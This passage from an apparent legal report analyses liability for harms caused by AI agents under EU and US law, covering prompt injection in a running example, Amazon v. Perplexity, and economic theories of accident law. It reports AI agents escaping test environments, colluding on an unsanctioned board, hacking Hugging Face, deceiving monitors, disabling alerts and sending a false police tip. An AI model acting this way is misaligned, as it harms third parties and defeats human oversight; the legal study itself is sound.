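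A firm that includes OpenClaw in a paid service is liable for defects in OpenClaw's code, even though the volunteers who wrote it are exempt. A firm that presents third-party skills as part of its product may be liable for defects in them too. The directive's example is a television sold as including a video app that the customer has to download from another company.

Marketplaces face less liability. An online platform that lets consumers buy from traders can be liable if it gives the average consumer the impression that it supplies the product itself, and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. ClawHub, which lists skills made by third parties, probably doesn't meet these conditions. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, if there is one.

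### Proving a defect in the EU

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what other products they will connect to it, and whether it can learn after its release. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that this behaviour causes.

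The model provider's best argument is that the public can't reasonably expect this model to resist every planted instruction, because no current model does. The existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect by itself. The friend would reply that people are entitled to expect that a forum comment won't make an agent destroy someone else's files. No court has yet decided how much resistance the public may expect.

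The provider can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence is unlikely to work for planted instructions, because researchers have documented them extensively and the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone knew how to fix it.

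The directive also helps victims with evidence. Once the friend presents a plausible claim, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant records and to compile new documents from the data it holds. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the friend only has to show that a defect, or its link to the deletion, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

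These powers may not be enough to obtain the best record of what the agent read and did, which is the harness log on the operator's computer. If the operator is not a party to the lawsuit, national law determines whether a court can order the operator to produce it.

If the friend proves a defect, the provider can't reduce its payment by blaming the author of the planted post or the operator's carelessness, because both people are third parties in the friend's claim. Only the friend's own fault can reduce the payment, such as giving the operator permission to delete the only copy. The provider could then try to recover some of the money from others under national law.

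A contract can't limit an injured person's claim under the directive either. If the agent had also destroyed the operator's own private photos, the provider's terms, which cap liability and exclude lost data, wouldn't block the operator's claim.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. It divides them among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system built on that model, and the deployer who uses the system. Model providers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. The main duties of system providers, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Deployers of high-risk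 systems must follow the instructions and monitor the system.

The division fails in the running example. A private person who uses an agent for errands isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act also largely exempts free and open-source systems that aren't high-risk, which probably includes OpenClaw. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. It argues that agents widen existing gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know. In the running example, the model provider may be the only party with substantial duties, and it can't see how the operator has set up the agent.

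The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts.

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. A breach of the Act can still help a victim's claim under the product liability directive, because a court presumes a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A missing log can trigger this presumption if the law required the product to keep one. However, the AI Act's logging rule applies to high-risk systems, which don't include an ordinary agent that runs errands for a user. It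 is also doubtful that the Act's duties on systemic risk are meant to prevent damage such as the loss of one person's photos.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who must prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did. The withdrawal matters most for harms that the product liability directive doesn't cover.

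### The deleted photos and the false accusation

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and destruction of data that isn't used for work at all.

| Harm in the running example | US product claim against the model provider | Claim under the EU directive |
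|---|---|---|
| False accusation | Doubtful, because the harm comes through words | Not covered |
| $3,000 purchase | Probably barred as a purely financial loss | Not covered |
| Stranger's private data | Difficult without injury or damage to property | Not covered, but a data protection claim remains possible |
| Friend's deleted photos | Possible if the files count as property | Covered if the photos are private and the deletion causes a loss |

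The friend has a realistic claim in the EU against a commercial model provider whose model reached the market after 9 December 2026. The folder's location on a storage company's servers shouldn't matter, because the directive protects data separately from property. But the directive doesn't cover the loss of any photos the friend used for work.

The claim may still be small. If the storage company can restore the folder for free or the friend has a copy, there may be no financial loss. If a recovery firm charges €600, the provider would owe €600. If the photos are gone for good, national law determines how to value them and whether the friend can recover anything for sentimental value. Under the directive, the friend would probably get nothing from the OpenClaw Foundation, the author of a free skill or the operator. A negligence claim against the operator would still be possible.

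The person accused on the forum can't use the directive to claim for damage to reputation, because that isn't on its list of compensable harms. The only harm likely to qualify is a medically recognised psychological injury caused by the accusation, but the provider would argue that the injury came from information and not from a defective product.

The accused person would otherwise have to sue the provider under national defamation law. The German rulings against Google give such a claim some support, because the courts treated statements in Google's machine-written summaries as the company's own. But Google wrote and displayed those summaries on its own search page. The model provider in the running example only sent text to a private computer, and the operator's harness published it on someone else's forum.

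## Computer-access law when an agent uses its owner's login

An agent that logs in to a shop with its owner's password has the owner's permission, but not necessarily the shop's. American hacking law prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". If the law requires the shop's permission, an operator or developer who ignores a ban on agents could face a federal hacking claim, and possibly prosecution. If the owner's permission is enough, the shop has to rely on its contract and technical defences.

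### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) began in 1984 as a law to protect government and financial data, and now covers practically every computer connected to the internet. It is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a website bringing the usual civil claim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information from it. It must also prove losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

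Because the rule covers only someone who acts "intentionally", a person who enters a protected area by accident hasn't broken it. Separate provisions cover damage such as deleted files. Some of them apply even if the intruder caused the damage recklessly or without fault, but the intruder must still have meant to get in.

The leading case on borrowed logins is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that showed users their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users gave Power access to their Facebook accounts, and during a promotion Power caused messages to go out to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power changed addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for what it did after the letter. Before that, Power could reasonably have thought the users' consent was enough.

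The court compared Facebook to a bank. A customer may lend a friend the key to a safe-deposit box, but if the bank throws the friend out for carrying a shotgun, the key doesn't entitle the friend to come back in. By this reasoning, a website can override its user's permission, but only once it has told the visitor to stay out. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself. A shop that bars agents only in its terms therefore has a weaker claim than one that has sent a letter or blocked the agent.

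In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because that depends on whether a user is entitled to access that area of the computer, not on the reason for doing so. An agent with a valid password seems to have authorized access under this test. But the Court didn't decide whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can, so the effect of a written ban on agents is still unsettled.

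### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Both rulings came before AI agents could shop. An appeals court first applied the CFAA to such an agent in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI startup Perplexity.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store. Comet came out in 2025, and its web requests lacked the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

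Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) also complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them secure. Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and California's similar statute. It called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying and an attack on users' freedom to choose.

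In court, Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its visits to the store are Perplexity's visits. Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*, where a company had also acted inside its users' accounts. Perplexity replied that its computers had never contacted Amazon's, and that data went from Amazon to the user's computer and only then to Perplexity, as screenshots. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store. Perplexity also argued that any intent the Assistant had was the user's.

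On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided, though she had indicated that it was a close call. In her view, Perplexity lacked authorization because Amazon hadn't given it, regardless of what users had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to block Comet easily met the $5,000 threshold. The order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the order never took full effect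 because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, and that Perplexity might then be entering Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. On 4 August the court cancelled the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

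Smith, writing for the court, reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon through that tool, because the user's browser contacted Amazon. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not enough by itself to count as entering Amazon's servers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

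The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires judges to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were illegal, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. The court was also not convinced that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the injunction. Amazon had only weak evidence that the Assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option, and only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

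In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. But Chesney's answer on permission still stands in one sense. The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, so it never decided whether Perplexity needed Amazon's consent. It didn't overrule *Power Ventures* either, but noted that the earlier decision had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

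The opinion covers only "access" under the two statutes, on the facts the parties presented. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. The court adds in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The ruling depended on how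 the judges believed Perplexity's system works, so the hacking claim could revive if Amazon can prove that it works differently. In early December 2026, the case still appeared to be pending in the district court, with no final judgment on any claim.

### What the ruling means for developers and users

The decision protects developers whose software runs on the user's own computer. The OpenClaw Foundation is in a better position than Perplexity was, because an OpenClaw agent contacts a shop from the operator's machine and the foundation ordinarily receives nothing. The model provider's role is closer to that of Perplexity's servers, since the provider receives text and returns a request to use a tool. On the court's reasoning, that isn't access to the shop either.

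A company that runs its customers' agents on its own servers has less protection. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. The advice is sensible, but it shows how much the ruling depends on how the agent is built. Two agents could use the same password to put the same kettle in the same basket, and only the developer whose own computer, rather than the customer's, sent the request would risk a hacking claim.

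Because the user is now the person who "accesses" the shop, any claim over unauthorized access would be against the user. Most such claims would fail, since the user has a valid account and breaking the terms isn't enough under *Power Ventures*. A claim would be stronger if the shop had told the user to stop and the user had then got around a block. Amazon has started giving such notice. Constantin reported that when customers sent Meta's Muse to its store in September 2026, they saw a message that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Even so, a shop would struggle to show $5,000 of loss from one customer, and closing the account is much cheaper than suing.

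Developers still face claims outside the CFAA. One is tortious interference, which here would mean knowingly getting customers to break their contracts with the shop. Another is trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone else's movable property, which courts have applied to computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites the data company hiQ as a warning. hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that copying public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking, but it later lost on breach of contract and had a $500,000 judgment entered against it. If a harness disguises its agents as an ordinary Chrome browser, as six products in Staufer and colleagues' index did, the shop has useful evidence for such a claim.

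Congress could settle whose permission counts, for example through the right of delegation that Senator Mark Warner has proposed.

### Agents that break in without being asked

Unlike Comet, whose users wanted to shop, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, and no human had told them to attack anyone. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

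METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers.

Anthropic reported less damaging incidents on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live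 internet access for its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Both companies were running their own models, so each was both model provider and operator. Neither could use the argument that won Perplexity its appeal, which was that a customer was using the tool. OpenAI had no customer in the Hugging Face test, so a court would have little trouble treating OpenAI as the user. The harder question would be whether anyone intended the access.

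### The intent gap

A prosecutor who charged OpenAI under the CFAA could easily show that someone got into Hugging Face's computers without permission, but would also have to prove that the access was intentional. The agents can't be guilty, because software isn't a person. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and none of OpenAI's staff is known to have wanted its agents in Hugging Face's systems. The agents' own apparent purpose matters only if the law treats it as the company's, and agency law doesn't treat software as an agent whose state of mind counts.

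*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for and nobody would be liable under current law. The false police tip shows that the problem isn't limited to hacking. Lying to the police is generally a crime only if the person knows the information is false, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known that the model was sending the tip.

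Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the Hugging Face attack is a concrete example of how agents expose gaps in cyberattack law. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue the developers and deployers of an agent that commits a cyberattack. The CFAA already lets victims sue, so his proposal matters mainly if it would also remove the need to prove that the company meant to break in. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their agents.

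The opposing view is that existing law already covers careless companies, through recklessness, negligence or trespass. The recklessness argument is the weakest, because the CFAA's provisions on reckless damage still require an intentional break-in. A company that repeats such a test after July 2026 without better isolation is plainly taking a known risk, but recklessness about the break-in itself isn't enough. American tort law, however, treats a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain to follow. A company whose agents escaped in nearly every run might meet that standard, but one that knew only that an escape was possible would not.

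Trespass to chattels has a similar problem because it requires intentional interference, although the defendant doesn't have to know that the interference is wrongful. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI met this requirement by deliberately starting the agents. OpenAI would answer that it meant them to stay in the test environment. In California, the victim must also show real harm to the computer or its data. The state Supreme Court applied this rule in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), rejecting Intel's claim over unwanted emails because they had not damaged its system.

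Negligence is the best answer to Weil because it doesn't require intent. A victim would have to show that a careful company would have isolated the agents properly or noticed sooner that they had escaped. OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the test, and held the records, so it couldn't blame an operator's settings. The economic-loss rule could still defeat the claim if the victim lost only the money it spent investigating and cleaning up.

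Weil's warning is therefore most convincing for crimes and for civil claims under statutes that require intent. It goes too far if it means that victims can't sue at all, and the Ninth Circuit took care in *Amazon v. Perplexity* to leave tort claims open. The law is still unsettled. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it remains unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

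Prompt injection leaves a smaller gap because someone wanted the agent to misbehave. In the running example, whoever planted the post can be guilty of using the agent as a tool, much like a burglar who sends a trained dog through a window, but the victim still has to find that person.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack has led to at least two lawsuits. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the first, a private suit over the agents' attacks, on 30 September. Around the same time, Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The company has an interest in the answer because its own models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests that summer, according to *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026).

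California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Boone describes two main theories in the suit. The first is public nuisance, a claim a government can bring against conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. The second is deception, because OpenAI had promised safety and security to the public while, Bonta says, its models cheated on tasks, deceived monitors and attacked third parties.

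Neither theory requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face, so the suit largely avoids the intent gap. Bonta has to show what the company knew about the danger. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That report came after the attack, so it is better evidence of a continuing danger than of what OpenAI knew in July.

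Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither remedy would directly compensate anyone an agent harmed. But a ruling on what OpenAI should have foreseen, or internal documents that become public during the case, could help victims with negligence claims.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and set up a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. The point about other laboratories is fair when assigning blame, but it also suggests that the industry knew of the danger. The court had apparently not ruled on the claims by early December.

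The federal government has so far issued a warning. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", Eastland reported. The task force didn't say what would happen to companies that failed to comply, and a statement of this kind doesn't give a victim a claim for damages.

### The purchase from the shop that bars agents

In the running example, the shop's CFAA claim against the operator over the $3,000 order would almost certainly fail. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the operator accessed the shop, but did so with a valid account, and the shop had not sent a letter or blocked access. Under *Power Ventures*, the ban in the shop's terms isn't enough for liability. It is also doubtful that the operator, who was asleep, intentionally accessed the shop that night, although giving an errand-running agent a shop login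 makes some visits intentional.

The claim would fail anyway because the shop's losses are too small. The shop received $3,000 for its goods, and a few hours of staff time spent examining one order won't reach the $5,000 minimum. California's statute has no minimum, but it too requires the defendant to have acted knowingly and without permission.

The shop has no better hacking claim against anyone else it can find. The harness ran on the operator's computer, the model provider only returned text, and the forum host had no contact with the shop. Whoever planted the post intended the agent to misbehave, but suing that person would be pointless while nobody can find them.

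A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to computer systems without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for a prosecution. The operator should be safe from a hacking charge in the EU for much the same reasons.

The shop can still close the operator's account for breach of contract, but it would have to prove a loss to collect more than a token sum. The operator probably still owes the $3,000, because a ban on agents protects the shop, and the operator can't use their own breach to cancel the order. The result would change if the shop had blocked the agent and the operator had installed a skill to disguise it, because the operator's position would then be much more like Power's after Facebook's letter. A company that sold the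 disguise to thousands of customers could cause losses far above $5,000.

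## Theories of who should bear the loss, and what insurers will cover

Under existing law, someone harmed by an AI agent may have no claim, or a good claim only against somebody who can't pay. Lawyers and economists disagree about how to change that. Their proposals affect safety as well as compensation, because whoever expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

### The cost of accidents and of preventing them

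Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, helped develop the standard model of accident law in the 1980s. It adds the harm that accidents cause to the money people spend on preventing them, and treats the lowest total as the best outcome. Let the operator spend x on precautions and the harness developer spend y. If p(x, y) is the chance of an accident given those precautions, and L is the loss when one happens, the aim is to choose x and y so as to minimise

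x + y + p(x, y)L

The last term is the expected harm, so a 2% chance of losing $50,000 counts as $1,000. In Shavell's version, the two parties are an injurer and a victim, but the same sum applies to two possible injurers.

In an invented example, an agent used for a year may cause a stranger a loss of $50,000. The operator can add a step that makes the agent ask before doing anything risky, which costs $300 a year, mostly in the operator's time. The developer can run the agent in a sandbox for $100.

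| Precautions | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Operator's confirmation step | $300 | 0.8% | $400 | $700 |
| Developer's sandbox | $100 | 1% | $500 | $600 |
| Both | $400 | 0.3% | $150 | $550 |

Using both precautions gives the lowest total cost, but by a small margin. Once the sandbox is in place, the confirmation step costs $300 and prevents another $350 of expected harm. With real agents, the confirmation step could easily cost more than the harm it prevents, since nobody has measured how much either precaution helps.

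Suppose that the operator alone is liable and can pay all the damages. The operator will add the confirmation step, because spending $300 cuts the expected damages from $1,000 to $400. The developer pays nothing for accidents and so has no financial reason to build the sandbox. Precautions and expected damages then total $700, although the developer could have brought the total down to $600 by spending $100. In Zhang and Xu's model of who should control an agent's access to accounts, an agent provider that bears only part of the harm likewise invests too little in safety, because the platform and other people receive some of the benefit.

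### Operators who can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses defendants who can't pay the full damages they owe. An operator who owns $10,000 can't lose more than that, however large the damages. Without the confirmation step, this operator has a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $200. The step reduces the expected payment to $80 but costs $300, which raises the operator's expected cost to $380. So the operator skips the step, and the total expected cost to operator and victim stays at $1,000. If the accident happens, the victim collects $10,000 and bears the other $40,000.

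In this example, the step pays for itself only if the operator has more than $25,000 to lose. Being hard to trace has much the same effect as being poor. If victims can trace a rich operator only half the time, taking the step reduces its expected damages by exactly $300, just enough to cover the step's cost. If they can trace it less often than that, the operator has no financial incentive to take the step.

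A private deal between the operator and the developer wouldn't solve the problem. The sandbox costs $100 and would save the poor operator only $100 in expected payments. The other $400 of benefit goes to strangers, who take no part in the bargaining.

Suppose the law requires the developer to provide the sandbox. The developer spends $100, the chance of an accident halves, and the total cost falls to $600. The operator still skips the confirmation step, so the total is $50 higher than in the best outcome, but it is $400 lower than when the operator is solely liable. This is the economic case for putting a duty on someone other than the person who started the agent. The argument depends on the developer having enough money, or fearing a regulator enough, to obey.

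The model leaves out other motives for taking care. Most people would rather not ruin a stranger, whether or not they could pay the damages, and a careful set-up also protects the operator's own files. But these motives are weakest for harms the operator never hears about, such as the lost place on the gym's waiting list.

### Negligence or strict liability

When both parties can pay, a negligence rule works well in this example. Suppose a court would find the operator careless for skipping the confirmation step and the developer careless for leaving out the sandbox. If the developer has built the sandbox, an operator who skips the step faces all $500 of expected damages and can avoid them by spending $300 on the step. If the operator has added the step, a developer without a sandbox faces $400 and can avoid it by spending $100 on one. Both therefore take care, and the total is $550.

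Strict liability split equally between the developer and the operator does slightly worse, because sharing a loss can weaken each party's reason to prevent it. The developer still builds the sandbox, but the confirmation step now saves the operator only $175, half of the $350. That is less than the $300 the step costs, so the operator skips it and the total is $600.

The main argument for strict liability is that it discourages people from running agents whose full cost exceeds their value. Shavell discussed how liability rules affect how much people do an activity in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). For example, if two careful parties spend $400 between them and leave strangers with $150 of expected harm, an agent worth $500 a year to its owner will still run under negligence, although its full cost is $550. Under strict liability, the $150 becomes part of the cost of running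 the agent, so the owner stops using it.

Negligence also requires a court to know what a careful party would have done. If the court doesn't know of a cheap precaution, it won't hold anyone liable for omitting it, whereas a strictly liable developer has a reason to look for it.

The strongest objection to a negligence rule is that careful people can still cause harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs in February 2025. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against purchases without permission, but it failed. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent in designing them. If OpenAI's safeguard was reasonable, a negligence rule would leave the loss with the victim, and the same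 failure could have cost far more.

### Strict liability for developers

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that rogue agents might leave nobody liable, makes a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a strict-liability category that includes blasting with explosives.

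Weil is mainly worried about catastrophes, where even the developer is judgment-proof. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of harm ignores nine-tenths of that risk, just as the operator with $10,000 ignores most of a $50,000 loss. He would therefore allow punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the company pays for the larger risk before the larger harm happens. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

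This reasoning fits accidents inside AI laboratories well. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the company disclosed that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. No private operator was involved, and the third party had little chance to protect itself. Under strict liability, the third party wouldn't have to work out which precaution had failed.

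An agent that runs errands fits the theory less well. American courts normally reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Harm to reputations, money or private data isn't physical, and millions of people now have agents. A court would have to stretch the category considerably to include everyday agents, so a strict liability rule for them would probably need a statute.

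Open-source developers are the hardest case for Weil's approach. Suppose 100,000 people run a free harness that has a sandbox but no confirmation step, and the expected harm is $500 per user per year. A strictly liable developer would owe about $50 million a year, with no revenue from the product. It could stop publishing the code, or it could continue and fail to pay, in which case the law would have shifted liability from the operator to a developer who is also judgment-proof. A duty to supply the sandbox is much easier to meet, since the contributors need to write it only once.

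A legislature could instead make the commercial model provider strictly liable, because it has money and can raise its prices. In the example, that would add $500 a year to a $240 subscription. If the figures were right, the higher price would fairly reflect the danger. But the provider can't see who runs a sandbox, so careful operators would pay as much as careless ones. A company that gives its weights away has no price to raise, and would have good reason to stop releasing them. Exempting everything free would also be a problem, because a victim's loss is no smaller when the agent was free.

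### Software without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that, because software lacks intentions, courts should judge an AI agent's behaviour by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Courts would hold the human or company behind the agent responsible. In Li's summary, responsibility falls on whoever is in the position of principal. Replacing a human assistant with a program would then not lower the standard of care.

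Under this theory, the conduct in the running example was clearly careless, because a human assistant would have been careless to read an anonymous post and then publicly accuse a named person without checking anything. The court needn't ask why the model did it or what the sleeping operator knew. The theory also provides a standard for judging software's conduct, which the comparison with employers lacks.

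It is less clear who the principal is. At a Reuters event in September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw. If the operator is the principal, the victim can again recover only $10,000, but if the model provider is the principal, it is liable for harm involving a forum and a mailbox it never knew about. The objection is much weaker when one company supplies the model, the harness and the platform.

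Mukherjee and Chang look more closely at the software in order to reach the people behind it. Their "operational agency" approach treats three features of an agent as evidence:

- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. A log might show the agent searching through several directories for the friend's folder before deleting it.
- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. The question is whether the system anticipated that the deletion would be permanent.
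- **Safety architecture** stands in for care, meaning whatever confirmation steps or limits could have stopped the agent.

The court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, covering developers, deployers, users and other AI systems, and use it to divide the blame. The agent doesn't become a legal person at any point.

Prompt injection exposes a weakness in this scheme. In the running example, the goal came from whoever planted the post. An agent's persistence in pursuing a planted goal is evidence of the attacker's intent, not the operator's or the provider's. Foresight is also hard to establish, because a model's written reasoning may not match what caused its act. The safety architecture is the most useful of the three, but a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim would examine it anyway. A graph can show that the developer, the operator and the host all contributed, but not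 whether the developer's share is 10% or 60%.

Mukherjee and Chang also describe a Roman rule that suggests a compromise. A master who let a slave manage a fund was liable in full for transactions he had ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might limit an operator's liability to the agent's budget. That could work for a shop, which can check the budget before it sells anything. But the limit would be unfair to the accused person, who never chose to deal with the agent.

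### Finding the step that went wrong

Yao would divide responsibility according to where the agent left the task its user had given it. When a person controls every step, the AI is an ordinary tool and product liability applies. When the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. When the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, Yao calls this drift and compares it to an employee's frolic. Yao would then release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

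A court would put four questions to the log about the particular step that did the harm:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the step fall within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did the agent do something risky without confirmation, such as an act that is irreversible, affects a third party or has legal consequences?

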